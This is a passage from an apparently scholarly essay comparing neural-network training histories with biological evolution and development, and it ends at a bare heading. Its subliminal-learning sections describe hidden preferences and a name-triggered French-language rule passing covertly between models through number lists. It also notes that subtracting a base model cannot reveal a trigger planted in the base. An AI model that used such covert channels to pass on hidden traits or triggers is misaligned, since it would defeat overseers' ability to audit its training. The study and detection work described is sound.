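Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, separated the effect of training order from that of the starting weights by training two identical copies of a small image network to recognise handwritten digits. One copy learned 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence.

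Mutlu made 20 such pairs. In 16 of them, the two networks reached accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of each other, both 97 per cent or higher. Mutlu then compared them at two internal layers, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when both networks represent the same images as alike to the same degree. The measure averaged 0.86, and the networks gave different answers for about 3 per cent of test images. In another experiment with five pairs, the internal difference was no smaller after 50,000 updates of shared training than after 10,000.

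The difference may have lasted because Mutlu used no weight decay, which erased the effects of the past in the two-weight network. Another possible reason is that the network's units output zero whenever their total input is negative. If a unit always outputs zero, its gradient is zero, so training doesn't change its incoming weights. When Mutlu let a hundredth of each negative input through, the remaining difference was smaller in all five pairs, by about a quarter on average, though five pairs are too few to be confident. An obvious next step would be to repeat the experiment with several strengths of weight decay.

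These results show that the route changed the networks, but they are weaker evidence that the route could be inferred from a trained network. Kwok and colleagues found that even a tiny early change can make two training runs diverge, so two networks taught in the same order, but with some trivial early difference, might have ended just as far apart as networks taught in different orders. Mutlu did not train such pairs. The study did find a slight trace of the order. When Mutlu trained new classifiers on the networks' internal activity with only 50 examples of each digit, the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first did about half a percentage point better, and they were ahead in 15 of the 20 pairs. That difference is far too small to identify the history of a single network, and it almost vanished with 500 examples.

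### A stable method with changing parts

Different routes may still lead to the same method. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits through the training of single models and found that the circuits' parts changed considerably. The study did not compare seeds.

One of their tasks was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In a Pythia model with 160 million weights, the circuit has three steps:

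1. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. A second group of heads uses this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Some of the later heads copy the remaining name into the answer, while others lower the probability of the repeated one.

One head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which continued sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", lost that role late in training while a third took over. The model's performance stayed steady throughout. Tigges and colleagues disrupted the connections between heads to measure how much each step of the name circuit depended on the expected ones. The scores were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that produce the answer. The scores did not shift sharply when individual heads changed roles.

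The circuit was also similar in models of up to 2.8 billion weights, with small differences, such as an additional type of head that the larger models used to detect the repeated name. But the researchers described the method as it was at the end of training, then looked for it at earlier checkpoints, so they could have missed another method working alongside it. They also chose tasks that small models can learn, and warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions. All the models learned from the same data, which would make their circuits more alike.

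Different heads perform induction across Wang and colleagues' four seeds, which fits the same pattern. So, at least for simple circuits, chance seems to affect which heads do a job more than how they do it.

### Reading a result that could have been different

The route a network takes through training can change how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs, even though it makes little difference on familiar ones. Two copies of BERT with nearly the same accuracy can respond very differently to rearranged sentences, and two models with the same training data can follow opposite rules for forming questions.

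How firmly training constrains a property is a better guide to whether it depends on the route than how abstract the property is. The loss of the two-weight network depends on the product of the weights but not on *D*, so every run reaches the same product but keeps its own value of *D*. Ordinary sentence pairs rarely penalise a model for relying on shared words, and a rare token gives it few examples to learn from, so training constrains the model only weakly in both cases. When several solutions have almost the same loss, the starting weights and the order of the data can determine which one a run reaches.

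Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who study a phenomenon across many seeds treat whatever is specific to one seed as noise. This is appropriate for learning what a training procedure tends to produce, but anyone who has to rely on one particular network needs to know those specifics, because its response to a rearranged sentence depends on its own weights and not on the average across seeds.

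We can understand how that network works even if its weights depend strongly on the path training took. Path dependence concerns the range of results a procedure could have produced, but we only need to explain the one it did produce. Multiplying 1.372 by 1.457 shows that the network doubles its input, wherever its weights started. A network trained on modular addition may use different frequencies if it starts from another seed, but the same trigonometry explains it. Similarly, a physiologist can measure one crab's conductances to explain that crab's rhythm. Conversely, a procedure that always produced the same billion weights would have no path dependence, but the resulting network could still be impossible to understand.

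Path dependence makes findings less reusable. When different routes lead to different mechanisms, investigators have to examine each system separately, and an average may describe none of them. In 2002 Jorge Golowasch and colleagues found that a model neuron with the average conductances of several working models can fail to behave like any of them. Similarly, averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one. One copy of BERT ended in the smaller basin while most of the others did not. Researchers can establish from the finished copy that it relies on shared words, but its final weights alone can't explain why it ended there. To find that out, they have to return to its seed and checkpoints.

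## Common descent and the transfer of findings

Hodgkin and Huxley measured the axons of squid, and medical students now learn their findings as an account of human nerves. Applying those findings to people requires a separate reason to expect squid and human nerves to work alike, and common descent is one. Two parts are *homologous* if both descend from a single part in a common ancestor. A human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper are homologous as forelimbs, and they share the same basic pattern of bones although the animals use them very differently.

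*Convergence* is another reason to expect findings to transfer between species. Squid and human eyes both have a lens that focuses an image onto a retina, but they evolved separately, since the last common ancestor of squid and humans probably had no more than a simple light-sensitive organ. All lenses obey the same optics, so an account of how a squid's eye focuses should largely apply to a fish's. Findings about the wiring do not transfer. In a human eye, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap, which causes the blind spot. A squid has no blind spot because its nerve fibres run behind the cells.

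When two animals evolved a trait independently, we also can't assume that their relatives share it. A scallop is much more closely related to a squid than we are, yet its eyes form images with a curved mirror. If squid and humans had inherited their camera-like eyes from a common ancestor, we would expect scallops to have them too, unless their lineage had lost them. Whether two parts are homologous can also depend on the level of description. The camera-like design of squid and human eyes is convergent, but their development is partly homologous because both lineages inherited the gene *Pax6*, which helps start the eye's growth.

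### Why a squid can stand in for a person

In 1929 the Danish physiologist August Krogh wrote that many problems have some animal in which they can be studied most conveniently. Physiologists call this Krogh's principle. It explains why Hodgkin and Huxley chose an axon wide enough to take an electrode, but not why their results should apply to animals with thinner axons.

Squid and humans inherited their sodium channels, the proteins that let sodium into the axon, from a common ancestor. In both animals the channel is one long protein chain with four similar sections, and the two chains are too alike to be a coincidence. Some single-celled relatives of animals also have a gene for such a channel, so the channel is probably older than nerves.

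Common descent makes a finding likely to transfer but doesn't guarantee it. In 1979 S. Y. Chiu and colleagues measured the currents in rabbit nerve fibres, which have a fatty sheath with gaps where the impulse is renewed. At the gaps they found a sodium current much like the squid's but almost no potassium current. The voltage there returns to rest as the sodium channels shut and charge leaks away. The squid account therefore explains how the impulse starts in these fibres but not how it ends.

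Physiologists can explain a single squid's axon without appealing to evolution, but they rely on shared ancestry when they generalise to other species. They do not need to know which selection pressures first favoured the axon's ion channels. According to Griffiths, Dobzhansky was referring to shared ancestry when he wrote that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution.

### Two receptors and their ancestor

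History plays a larger part in research on hormone receptors, where it helped biochemists work out a mechanism. A steroid receptor is a protein with a pocket. When the right hormone enters the pocket, the receptor changes shape and switches genes on. The glucocorticoid receptor, which regulates the response to stress, responds to cortisol. The mineralocorticoid receptor, which regulates salt balance, responds to aldosterone and, less strongly, to cortisol. The two arose from the duplication of one ancestral receptor roughly 450 million years ago (Carroll, Ortlund and Thornton, 2011, *Mechanisms for the Evolution of a Derived Function*). Biochemists wanted to know which amino acids make the glucocorticoid receptor respond to cortisol alone.

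*Collective Dynamics Differentiates Functional Divergence in Protein Evolution* recounts how researchers compared the two human receptors and swapped the amino acids at two positions that looked important, 106 and 111. The resulting receptors bound no hormone. Both proteins had been changing for 450 million years, and an amino acid that works in one may not work with the other amino acids in its relative. Biologists call this dependence between changes *epistasis*.

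Joseph Thornton and his colleagues avoided the problem by reconstructing the ancestral receptor. They arranged the sequences of many living animals' receptors in a family tree and calculated the most probable amino acid at each position in the ancestral protein. If one position holds serine in the mineralocorticoid receptors and in shark glucocorticoid receptors, but proline in the glucocorticoid receptors of bony fish and mammals, the ancestor probably had serine. The tree thus shows which lineage changed and roughly when, whereas comparing two human proteins shows only that they differ. The researchers then made the ancestral protein in the laboratory and found that it responded to both aldosterone and cortisol.

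In *Crystal Structure of an Ancient Protein*, Ortlund and colleagues (2007) introduced the historical changes into an ancestral receptor and found seven that together reproduce the modern receptor's preference for cortisol.

- A change from serine to proline at position 106 bends the protein and brings position 111 close to the hormone. A change from leucine to glutamine at 111 then makes a new contact with cortisol. Together they shift the receptor's preference towards cortisol.
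- Three further changes remove the remaining response to aldosterone, but by themselves they destabilise the receptor so much that it responds to nothing.
- Two *permissive* changes have little effect of their own. They stabilise parts of the protein so that it can tolerate the other three.

The comparison of human receptors had therefore identified two of the right positions, but it failed because the new amino acids were in the wrong surroundings. It could not have revealed the permissive changes, because they had no visible effect.

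Restoring a lost function is just as hard. Bridgham and colleagues (2009) tried to do so by reversing the key changes in a later ancestral receptor that already bound cortisol preferentially, but the resulting receptor did not work. Five later changes had improved the fit to cortisol but destabilised parts of the protein needed for the old shape. The old function returned only when the researchers reversed those five changes as well.

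Nobody has a sample of the ancestral protein, so the reconstruction could be wrong. *Evolution of Minimal Specificity and Promiscuity in Steroid Hormone Receptors* describes a test on an even older receptor, whose sequence was uncertain at many positions. The researchers generated a million alternative sequences, chose the five most probable and made those proteins. Each differed from the best estimate at 55 to 59 positions, yet all five responded to oestrogens, as it did, and were unresponsive to the same other steroids. This makes the conclusion about what the protein did much safer, although its exact sequence remains uncertain.

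An oyster receptor shows how present structure can mislead. It is related to our oestrogen receptor but is always switched on, and bulky amino acids fill the pocket where a hormone would bind. In *Vestigialization of an Allosteric Switch*, researchers introduced historical changes into the reconstructed ancestor, and two that stabilise the active shape were enough to leave it permanently on. The pocket filled up later, after it had lost its function. The present structure alone cannot show which changes came first, so it is easy to mistake the filled pocket for the cause.

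Harms and Thornton (2013) observe in *Evolutionary biochemistry* that evolution determines which proteins exist, while physics and chemistry determine their properties, and that scientists usually study the two separately. The receptors show what biochemists gain by studying them together, but they still fit the general argument for present-state explanation, because a modern glucocorticoid receptor would prefer cortisol even if a chemist had assembled it without knowing its ancestry. Biochemists needed history in the weak sense, because there were far too many possible combinations of changes to test, and they used the family tree to choose which ones to try and in which protein.

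### Similar networks without a common ancestor

Two networks that start from different random weights have no common ancestor, so any circuits they share are convergent. Olah and his collaborators use the term *universality* when the same features and circuits appear repeatedly across networks. Olah reports in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* that every vision network he has studied contains neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse patterns. Some artificial neurons also resemble ones that neuroscientists had already found in brains, which share no ancestor with the networks.

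Olah qualifies his comparison with echolocation in bats and dolphins. Echolocation is an ability, whereas a feature is part of a network's internal machinery, so a better comparison may be two species that independently come to use the same chemical. Two networks that build a feature with the same circuit would resemble two species in which the same mutation arose independently. The claim that networks share circuits is much stronger than the claim that they share features, and evidence for shared features does not support it.

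Later studies support universality only in part. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 language models trained from different random seeds, and found counterparts in the other models for only 1 to 5 per cent of the neurons. Features might still recur where neurons do not, because a network can spread the same information over its neurons in many ways. But researchers have to extract features with a tool, and its results vary too. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained such a tool repeatedly on the same part of one language model, changing only the tool's seed, and found that about 30 per cent of the features were shared. Extracting different features from two networks therefore does not necessarily mean that the networks differ.

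Researchers have good reason to look for induction heads in a new language model, because it is trained on the same task as earlier models and has a similar design. But they have no reason to expect one at a particular position, such as layer 5, head 3, because training with a different random seed can change its position. When training only weakly constrains what a model learns, as with the rule for forming questions, convergence is not a reason to expect different models to use even the same method.

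### A preference passed on through numbers

Networks have ancestors when developers fine-tune them from a finished "base" model. Two models fine-tuned from one base begin with the same weights, so head 3 in layer 5 of one is homologous to head 3 in layer 5 of the other. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect, *subliminal learning*, that seemed to depend on this relationship.

Researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except properly formatted numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" from the same base model on the rest. The fine-tuning data included neither the instruction nor any mention of owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before fine-tuning. When teacher and student came from different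 base models, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model, the student generally did not acquire the preference. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same weights.

A short calculation suggests why the base matters. Let *d* be the small change to the base's weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let *g* be the list of slopes of the model's output, on some input, with respect to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the base's by roughly *g*·*d*. A student that starts from the base and learns to copy the teacher's output changes its weights by *η*(*g*·*d*)*g*, where *η* is the step size. Multiplying this step by *d* shows whether it follows the teacher's change:

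*η*(*g*·*d*)*g* · *d* = *η*(*g*·*d*)² ≥ 0.

A square is never negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. Suppose *d* is (3, −1) and *g* is (1, 2). Then *g*·*d* is 1, and the student moves along (1, 2), slightly towards the teacher. A student from another base might have slopes of (−1, 2) on the same input. To raise its output by the same amount, it would move along (−1, 2), which is against *d* because (−1, 2)·(3, −1) is −5. The argument holds only for small steps, and it doesn't guarantee that a student moves noticeably.

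The effect also appears in small image networks. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes networks with ten outputs for the ten digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits, and the student learns only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. In Cloud's version, a student with the teacher's starting weights then recognised more than half of real handwritten digits, while students with other starting weights did not benefit.

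Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether a skill could pass in the same way. They trained a Qwen model to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. When they trained a second copy of the same base model only on those answers, its letter-counting score rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. A Nemotron model trained on answers from a Qwen teacher scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 for a control, although it could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9 per cent. They also passed on a hidden rule through number lists. The teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, and its students answered in French to 23.5 per cent of such prompts and to none that contained a man's name.

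### How much the shared base matters

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that subliminal learning can occur when teacher and student have different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two must share them. Tang et al. fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a model without the preference. They used Pythia and OLMo models, which let them vary the starting weights and the training text separately. They had to train two Pythia models themselves, because released models that were supposed to have different starting weights turned out to share them.

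| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the same trained base | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: the same trained base | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
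| OLMo: training text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Some preference passes even between unrelated models. In the last row, 774 students beat every control, while chance would rarely have produced more than 229. Sharing a trained base makes the effect far stronger, and it matters more than sharing only the random starting weights, which helped in Pythia but made no clear difference in OLMo. The medians exclude students that failed to beat the controls, and many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after enough training to damage the student's general language ability.

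Students from the same base as the teacher no longer had a consistent advantage when Tang and colleagues trained them on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of on numbers the teacher had written. Ancestry probably matters little here because the probabilities include the one for "bear", which a student from any family can learn from. In a related test, they trained a larger Pythia model on a smaller one's most likely tokens, and almost no preference transferred once they had removed animal names.

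Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation based on the model's activations. Telling a model to love cats shifts its activations in a particular direction, and a student trained on its numbers learns a shift in nearly the same direction. When they reversed the student's shift along that direction, more than half of the preference disappeared. They also tested whether adding a trait's direction to a model's activations helps it predict numbers written by a model with that trait. It helped reliably when the direction and the numbers came from the same model, but directions from OLMo made predictions of Qwen's numbers worse. Between two OLMo models with a common ancestor, each model's directions helped to predict the other's numbers. This limits universality as well, since Qwen and OLMo both represent the concept of a cat,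 but differently.

Common descent makes this kind of transfer much easier, but whether it is observed depends on the training method and the prompt. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, used LoRA, a common method that freezes the base's weights and trains a small addition to them. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when its opening instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent without them, close to the original 8.9. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights instead. Tang and colleagues did get it by training all the weights in a small Pythia model, so the effect does not always depend on LoRA.

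### Subtracting the base model

Common descent also lets a researcher compare the activations of two models neuron by neuron. Neuron 500 in a fine-tuned model is the same neuron as neuron 500 in its base model, after further training, so subtracting the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's leaves only what fine-tuning changed. Subtracting the activations of unrelated models is meaningless, because neuron 500 in one has no connection with neuron 500 in the other.

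Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used this to find out what a model had been fine-tuned on without looking at the data. They ran each model and its base on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and, at each of the first five tokens, averaged the difference between their activations *h* in a middle layer:

*δ* = average of (*h*_fine-tuned − *h*_base).

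They then translated *δ* into the words it most resembles, and added a multiple of it to the model's activations to exaggerate whatever had changed. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number lists. For this model, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the text had nothing to do with animals. When they added *δ*, the model's response to a request for a joke about a barista mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

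To test how informative the comparison was, they gave the results to another language model, GPT-5, and asked it to identify what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. GPT-5 identified the general subject for 91 per cent of the models when it had the comparison and could ask five questions, but for only 39 per cent when it could ask fifty questions without the comparison. It got most of the details right for 30 per cent of the models with the comparison and 1 per cent without it. It identified the model with a preference for cats without asking any questions.

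Minder and colleagues also tested whether *δ* affects the model's behavior. They replaced the part of each fine-tuned model's activations that lies along *δ* with the base model's values, much as Bridgham and colleagues had put ancestral amino acids back into a later receptor. The models got worse at predicting the text they had been fine-tuned on, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text. The trace therefore seems to come from overfitting. Every fine-tuning example was about the same subject, so the model apparently learned to represent that subject regardless of the input.

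This also explains the method's limits. When the researchers mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of ordinary text, GPT-5's average score never rose above 2 out of 5. Broad training, such as turning a base model into a chat assistant, left little or no readable trace. So although the results are strong evidence about models fine-tuned on one unusual subject, they are weak evidence about the models that companies release.

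Someone who has only a model's final weights can use the base model as a partial substitute for the missing training record. Developers of open models often publish the base but none of the checkpoints between it and the finished model. A more distant ancestor can also serve in place of the immediate parent. In one test, Minder and colleagues had GPT-5 infer what chat models trained on false facts had been taught. It did about as well with the base model for comparison as with the chat model from just before that training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports identifying a student's hidden trait from the base model and the change in the student's weights, without the data that taught the trait. A model's ancestry may also be recoverable, since in 2025 Sally Zhu and colleagues developed statistical tests that use two models' weights to judge whether they were trained independently.

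A base model is only one checkpoint, though, so subtracting it from the fine-tuned model cannot reveal a scaffold that formed during fine-tuning and then disappeared, or the order in which two changes arose. Subtraction also hides whatever the base already contained. If someone had planted a trigger phrase in the base model's training data, both models would respond to the phrase, and the subtraction would remove the evidence.

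## Where gradient training differs from evolution and development

Subtracting a base model from a fine-tuned one works because fine-tuning starts from a copy of the base model's weights. An animal inherits genes from its parents and has to grow its own brain. How much such differences matter depends on which biological process we compare training with, and researchers have proposed three.

| If training is like | the final weights are like | a checkpoint is like | a run with another seed is like |
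|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | the genome of a living species | the genome of an ancestor | a separate lineage |
| Embryonic development | a newborn's body | an embryo | another embryo of the same species |
| Learning | an experienced brain | the same brain when younger | another individual's brain |

### Evolution, growth or learning

Computer scientists call training "learning", but the neuroscientist Anthony Zador thinks the word is misleading. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) mentions a network that was trained on more than ten million labelled examples to answer questions about pictures. A child who asked one question every second, day and night, would need about four months to hear that many answers. Most animals have far less time to learn. A colt walks within hours, and a spider can hunt from the start. Closely related species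 of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and complexity, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

Zador concludes that evolution encoded most animal behaviour in the genome. A network that starts from random weights inherits no such behaviour, so its training has to accomplish what both evolution and learning do in animals. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be just as accurate, or inaccurate, a name for this training as "supervised learning".

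The comparison with evolution fails where populations matter, because a training run has only one network. Erden (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, looks for a population inside the network, treating the random starting weights as the variation and gradient descent as the selection that strengthens the useful ones. Mutation keeps supplying a species with new variants, whereas all of a network's variation is present at the start. The analogy is ingenious but strained, because selection changes how common each variant is, while gradient descent changes the weights themselves.

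Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, compare training with development instead. In their analogy, the written description of an algorithm corresponds to the genome, and "development" covers everything that turns the description into a trained model, including programming and training. The research field is what evolves, as each year's conference papers vary, inherit traits from earlier papers, and pass some of them on to later ones. Kaznatcheev and Kording admit that they don't know what the field's "genes" are. They also address the objection that researchers don't invent at random. They reply that random mutations don't have random effects on an animal's body either, because development shapes those effects.

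An attention head's development is the course of training, and its evolution is the series of designs that led engineers to attention heads. But an embryo gets most of its instructions from its genome, whereas a network gets most of its instructions from data. As a result, the wiring of all 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* is largely the same from one animal to the next within an inbred strain, while two networks trained from the same code can have their induction heads in different places.

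Learning within a lifetime starts from a brain that already has structure. Rat pups form a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest. Their ability to make maps is innate, but they learn what each map contains. Fine-tuning resembles this more than initial training does, because it also starts from organised weights. Olah's *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* describes another comparison. A trained language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, so some researchers compare training to evolution and this quick adaptation to learning within a lifetime. However, the adaptation doesn't change the weights, so the model starts the next conversation without the examples unless someone supplies them again.

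No single comparison covers everything that matters here. Training has evolution's starting point (no inherited knowledge), development's single individual, and learning's dependence on experience.

### Fitting without a rule

Some neuroscientists think that what these comparisons share matters more than the choice between them. Evolution, brains and trained networks all adjust a huge number of settings, little by little, until the system fits its surroundings, and none of them is directed at finding a simple rule. This idea is called *direct fit*. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* reports simulations that suggest such fitting is a workable way to learn to see, and likens it to how natural selection fits organisms to their environment.

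A large network trained on points from a sine wave between −5 and 5 will predict new points in that range almost perfectly, but at 10 its answer will usually be badly wrong. A researcher who examined the network only inside the range might find something that looks like a sine function and conclude that the network had discovered the rule. On the direct-fit view, the sine is there because the researcher put it in the data, and the network has only learned to interpolate between its examples.

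If this is right, a researcher has a reason to keep the training data even when she understands the mechanism. How far she can trust a prediction depends on whether the new input lies among the training examples or outside them, and she can't read this directly from the final weights.

The direct-fit view goes too far when it treats every rule inside a network as incidental. The network trained on modular (clock-face) addition failed when Nanda and colleagues deleted the waves from its output, so it was using trigonometry, wherever the regularity came from. A defender of direct fit could reply that the pairs this network had never seen lay among pairs it had, so its success on them doesn't show that it could go beyond the range of its training.

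### A genome too small for the brain

Evolution can't set the connections of a human brain one by one, because the genome has no room for them. Zador's calculation is short. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. A complete list of connections would therefore need

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

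some 600,000 times the six billion bits that the genome can hold. (The worm has no such problem, since a table of every possible connection among its 302 neurons has only about 90,000 entries.) The human genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain, and Zador calls this narrow passage from one generation to the next the *genomic bottleneck*.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, built a bottleneck of this kind for artificial networks. They gave every neuron in a large network a label made of zeros and ones. A much smaller network, the "genome", took the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. They then repeated three steps:

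1. They trained the large network for a short time to read handwritten digits.
2. They trained the small network to reproduce the large one's weights from the labels.
3. They replaced the large network's weights with the small one's approximations and began again.

A genome of about 2,000 numbers produced a network of about 600,000 weights that classified 94 per cent of new digits correctly before any training of its own. Ordinary training reached about 98 per cent. A genome about a third as large produced a network that scored 79 per cent before training.

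Zador suggested that squeezing knowledge through a bottleneck would keep general knowledge and lose details specific to one task. The evidence for this is mixed. Networks that "inherited" digit reading were slightly slower to learn to recognise clothing than networks that started from random weights. In a deeper network for colour photographs, inherited early layers helped with a new task, reading house numbers, but inherited final layers slowed learning. Shuvaev and colleagues also trained both networks by gradient descent and did not intend to model an embryo realistically. Their experiment shows that a short set of rules can specify a capable network, but it is weaker evidence about how real genomes do so.

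Ordinary training has no bottleneck, since each gradient step can change one weight without changing its neighbour. This removes one of the best reasons for studying development. Alberch could explain which toe a frog loses because evolution can alter a foot only through the process that builds it. Networks still share weights where engineers have designed them to, as in image networks that apply one detector everywhere in a picture. Olah compares this repetition with the repeated segments of an animal's body, but points out that segments evolved without a designer.

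Development is therefore less necessary for explaining a network's form than for explaining a foot's. But the lack of a bottleneck probably makes finished networks harder to understand. The weights produced through Shuvaev and colleagues' genome could be described in fewer dimensions than those of an ordinary network. Ordinary training doesn't force a million weights to follow a few rules, and clues from earlier checkpoints are more useful to researchers when the weights have little order.

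### A slope instead of a mutation

Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, and selection then keeps some of them. A network can be trained this way too. *Functional symmetry and reproducibility of the evolutionary process* describes a procedure that makes two copies of a network, one with a random amount added to each connection weight and the other with the same amounts subtracted. It runs both copies and the original on a stream of 100 symbols, keeps whichever has the smallest error, and repeats.

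A little geometry shows how much slower this is. Let *g* be the gradient, |*g*| its length, and *ε* the length of a small step. A step straight down the slope lowers the loss by about *ε*|*g*|. A step of the same length in a random direction changes the loss by *ε*|*g*| cos *φ*, where *φ* is the angle between that direction and the gradient. One of two opposite steps always goes downhill, so the better copy gains *ε*|*g*||cos *φ*|. In a network with *n* weights, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient, and the average size of cos *φ* is about

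√(2/(π*n*)).

For a million weights this is 0.0008, so a round of random search makes about 1/1,250 as much progress as a gradient step of the same length.

Gradient training differs from evolution in that a researcher can calculate the reason for each change. When biologists ask why one population of *E. coli* evolved the ability to use citrate, they have to allow for chance, because the usefulness of citrate doesn't explain why the mutation occurred when it did. With a checkpoint, the next batch of data and the training procedure's running totals, a researcher can recompute a gradient step and find out which examples pushed a given weight up or down. The training record therefore explains more than a fossil record does. Chance still enters through the random seed, but developers can record the seed.

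Gradient training and natural selection search in different ways, but they may still find similar circuits. Frank (2025), in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, treats natural selection as learning by trial and error. He knows of no limit on information processing that would force organisms and machines to use very different circuits for fairly simple problems, though he adds that how similar their circuits are is mostly unknown. Until researchers compare more of them, the difference between following gradients and selecting among mutations is a reason to study the two histories differently, but not a reason to expect different circuits.

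### An objective on file

Simon and colleagues point out that a deep learning system's architecture, data, objective and learning rule are all explicit. Natural selection has no written objective, so biologists infer what it favoured from the organisms that survived. This is why they could disagree about whether oddly shaped sperm are defective or specialised.

However, developers train a modern language model on a series of objectives. After *pre-training*, the long first stage of predicting the next token, they usually train it on examples of good answers. They often train it further to give answers that score highly with a *reward model*, a second network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. At that stage, the objective is recorded only in the reward model's weights. Nobody wrote it, and it may contain mistakes that nobody knows about. For example, if people tended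 to prefer longer answers, the reward model may have learned to reward length.

The order of the objectives also matters. Erden argues that training a network on a new task destroys old knowledge, since nothing in the new loss favors keeping it. In animals, a change in a few regulatory genes may switch off an ancestral structure without removing the genes that build it, so the structure can return later. Erden overstates the contrast, because some networks do keep old circuits and suppress them only on familiar inputs, as the bracket classifiers seem to have done. But where training has overwritten a mechanism, only a checkpoint saved earlier can show that it existed.

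Gradient training has a written objective, so researchers have less need to infer past selection from a network's present parts. The written objective also makes the training record more useful, because someone with only the final weights doesn't know which objectives the developers used, or in what order.

### Ancestors had to live

Every ancestor of a living animal survived long enough to reproduce, and every embryo has to stay alive while it grows. Shuvaev and colleagues illustrate what this costs a slow learner with a simple model. If *c* is the share of tasks an animal gets right at a given time and *α* measures how much the tasks matter, its chance *p* of being alive changes at each step according to

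*p*(*t* + 1) = *p*(*t*)[1 − *α*(1 − *c*(*t*))].

Suppose an animal gives one answer per step, and each wrong answer kills it with probability *α* = 0.1. Without learning, an animal that is right 94 per cent of the time from birth has a 94 per cent chance of surviving ten steps. One that guesses among ten answers, and so is right 10 per cent of the time, has a 39 per cent chance. Learning would narrow the gap, but only for animals that live long enough to learn.

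Unlike an organism, a network can get almost everything wrong at a checkpoint and still continue training. Training has a weaker constraint, which is that gradient descent needs a nonzero slope to follow. For example, a network that learns to double its input by multiplying it by two weights cannot leave the point where both weights are zero. Its answers there are useless, but each weight's slope is proportional to the other weight, so both slopes are zero.

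An organism's ancestors had to survive, which helps biologists infer what they were like when no record exists. Thornton and his colleagues could assume that the ancestral hormone receptors worked, and this helped them make sense of the permissive changes. Researchers can't assume the same of an early checkpoint, which may not have worked at all. Because a network doesn't have to survive during training, fewer of its final features can be relics of earlier needs, and there is less to explain by its history. But that history is also harder to infer from the finished network, so researchers depend more on saved checkpoints.

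### Reading, altering and repeating

Olah stresses access to all the weights more than any other advantage over neuroscience. This access makes a network's history less necessary, because a researcher who can read and understand the present state doesn't have to estimate it from the past. She can also change one weight by a known amount and then restore it, which neuroscientists can't do with a synapse.

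Developers can record a network's training much more completely than biologists can record evolution. Lenski's long-term experiment with E. coli keeps frozen samples of the bacteria, but no full record of the chance events that affected them between samples, and no biologist can remove one drought from a lineage's history and let it evolve again. Developers can keep the code, the data in order, the random seed and as many checkpoints as they have room for, then rerun the training with one thing changed. For example, they can leave out a group of documents and see whether a behaviour still appears.

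Rounding differences and cost limit this advantage. Graphics processors often add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, which changes the rounding. Kwok and colleagues found that extremely small early changes can make runs diverge, so the same seed doesn't guarantee the same network unless the developers also control the hardware and software. A researcher can repeat a run of a small model many times, but only a few organisations can afford to repeat one of the largest runs even once.

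### Who has the records

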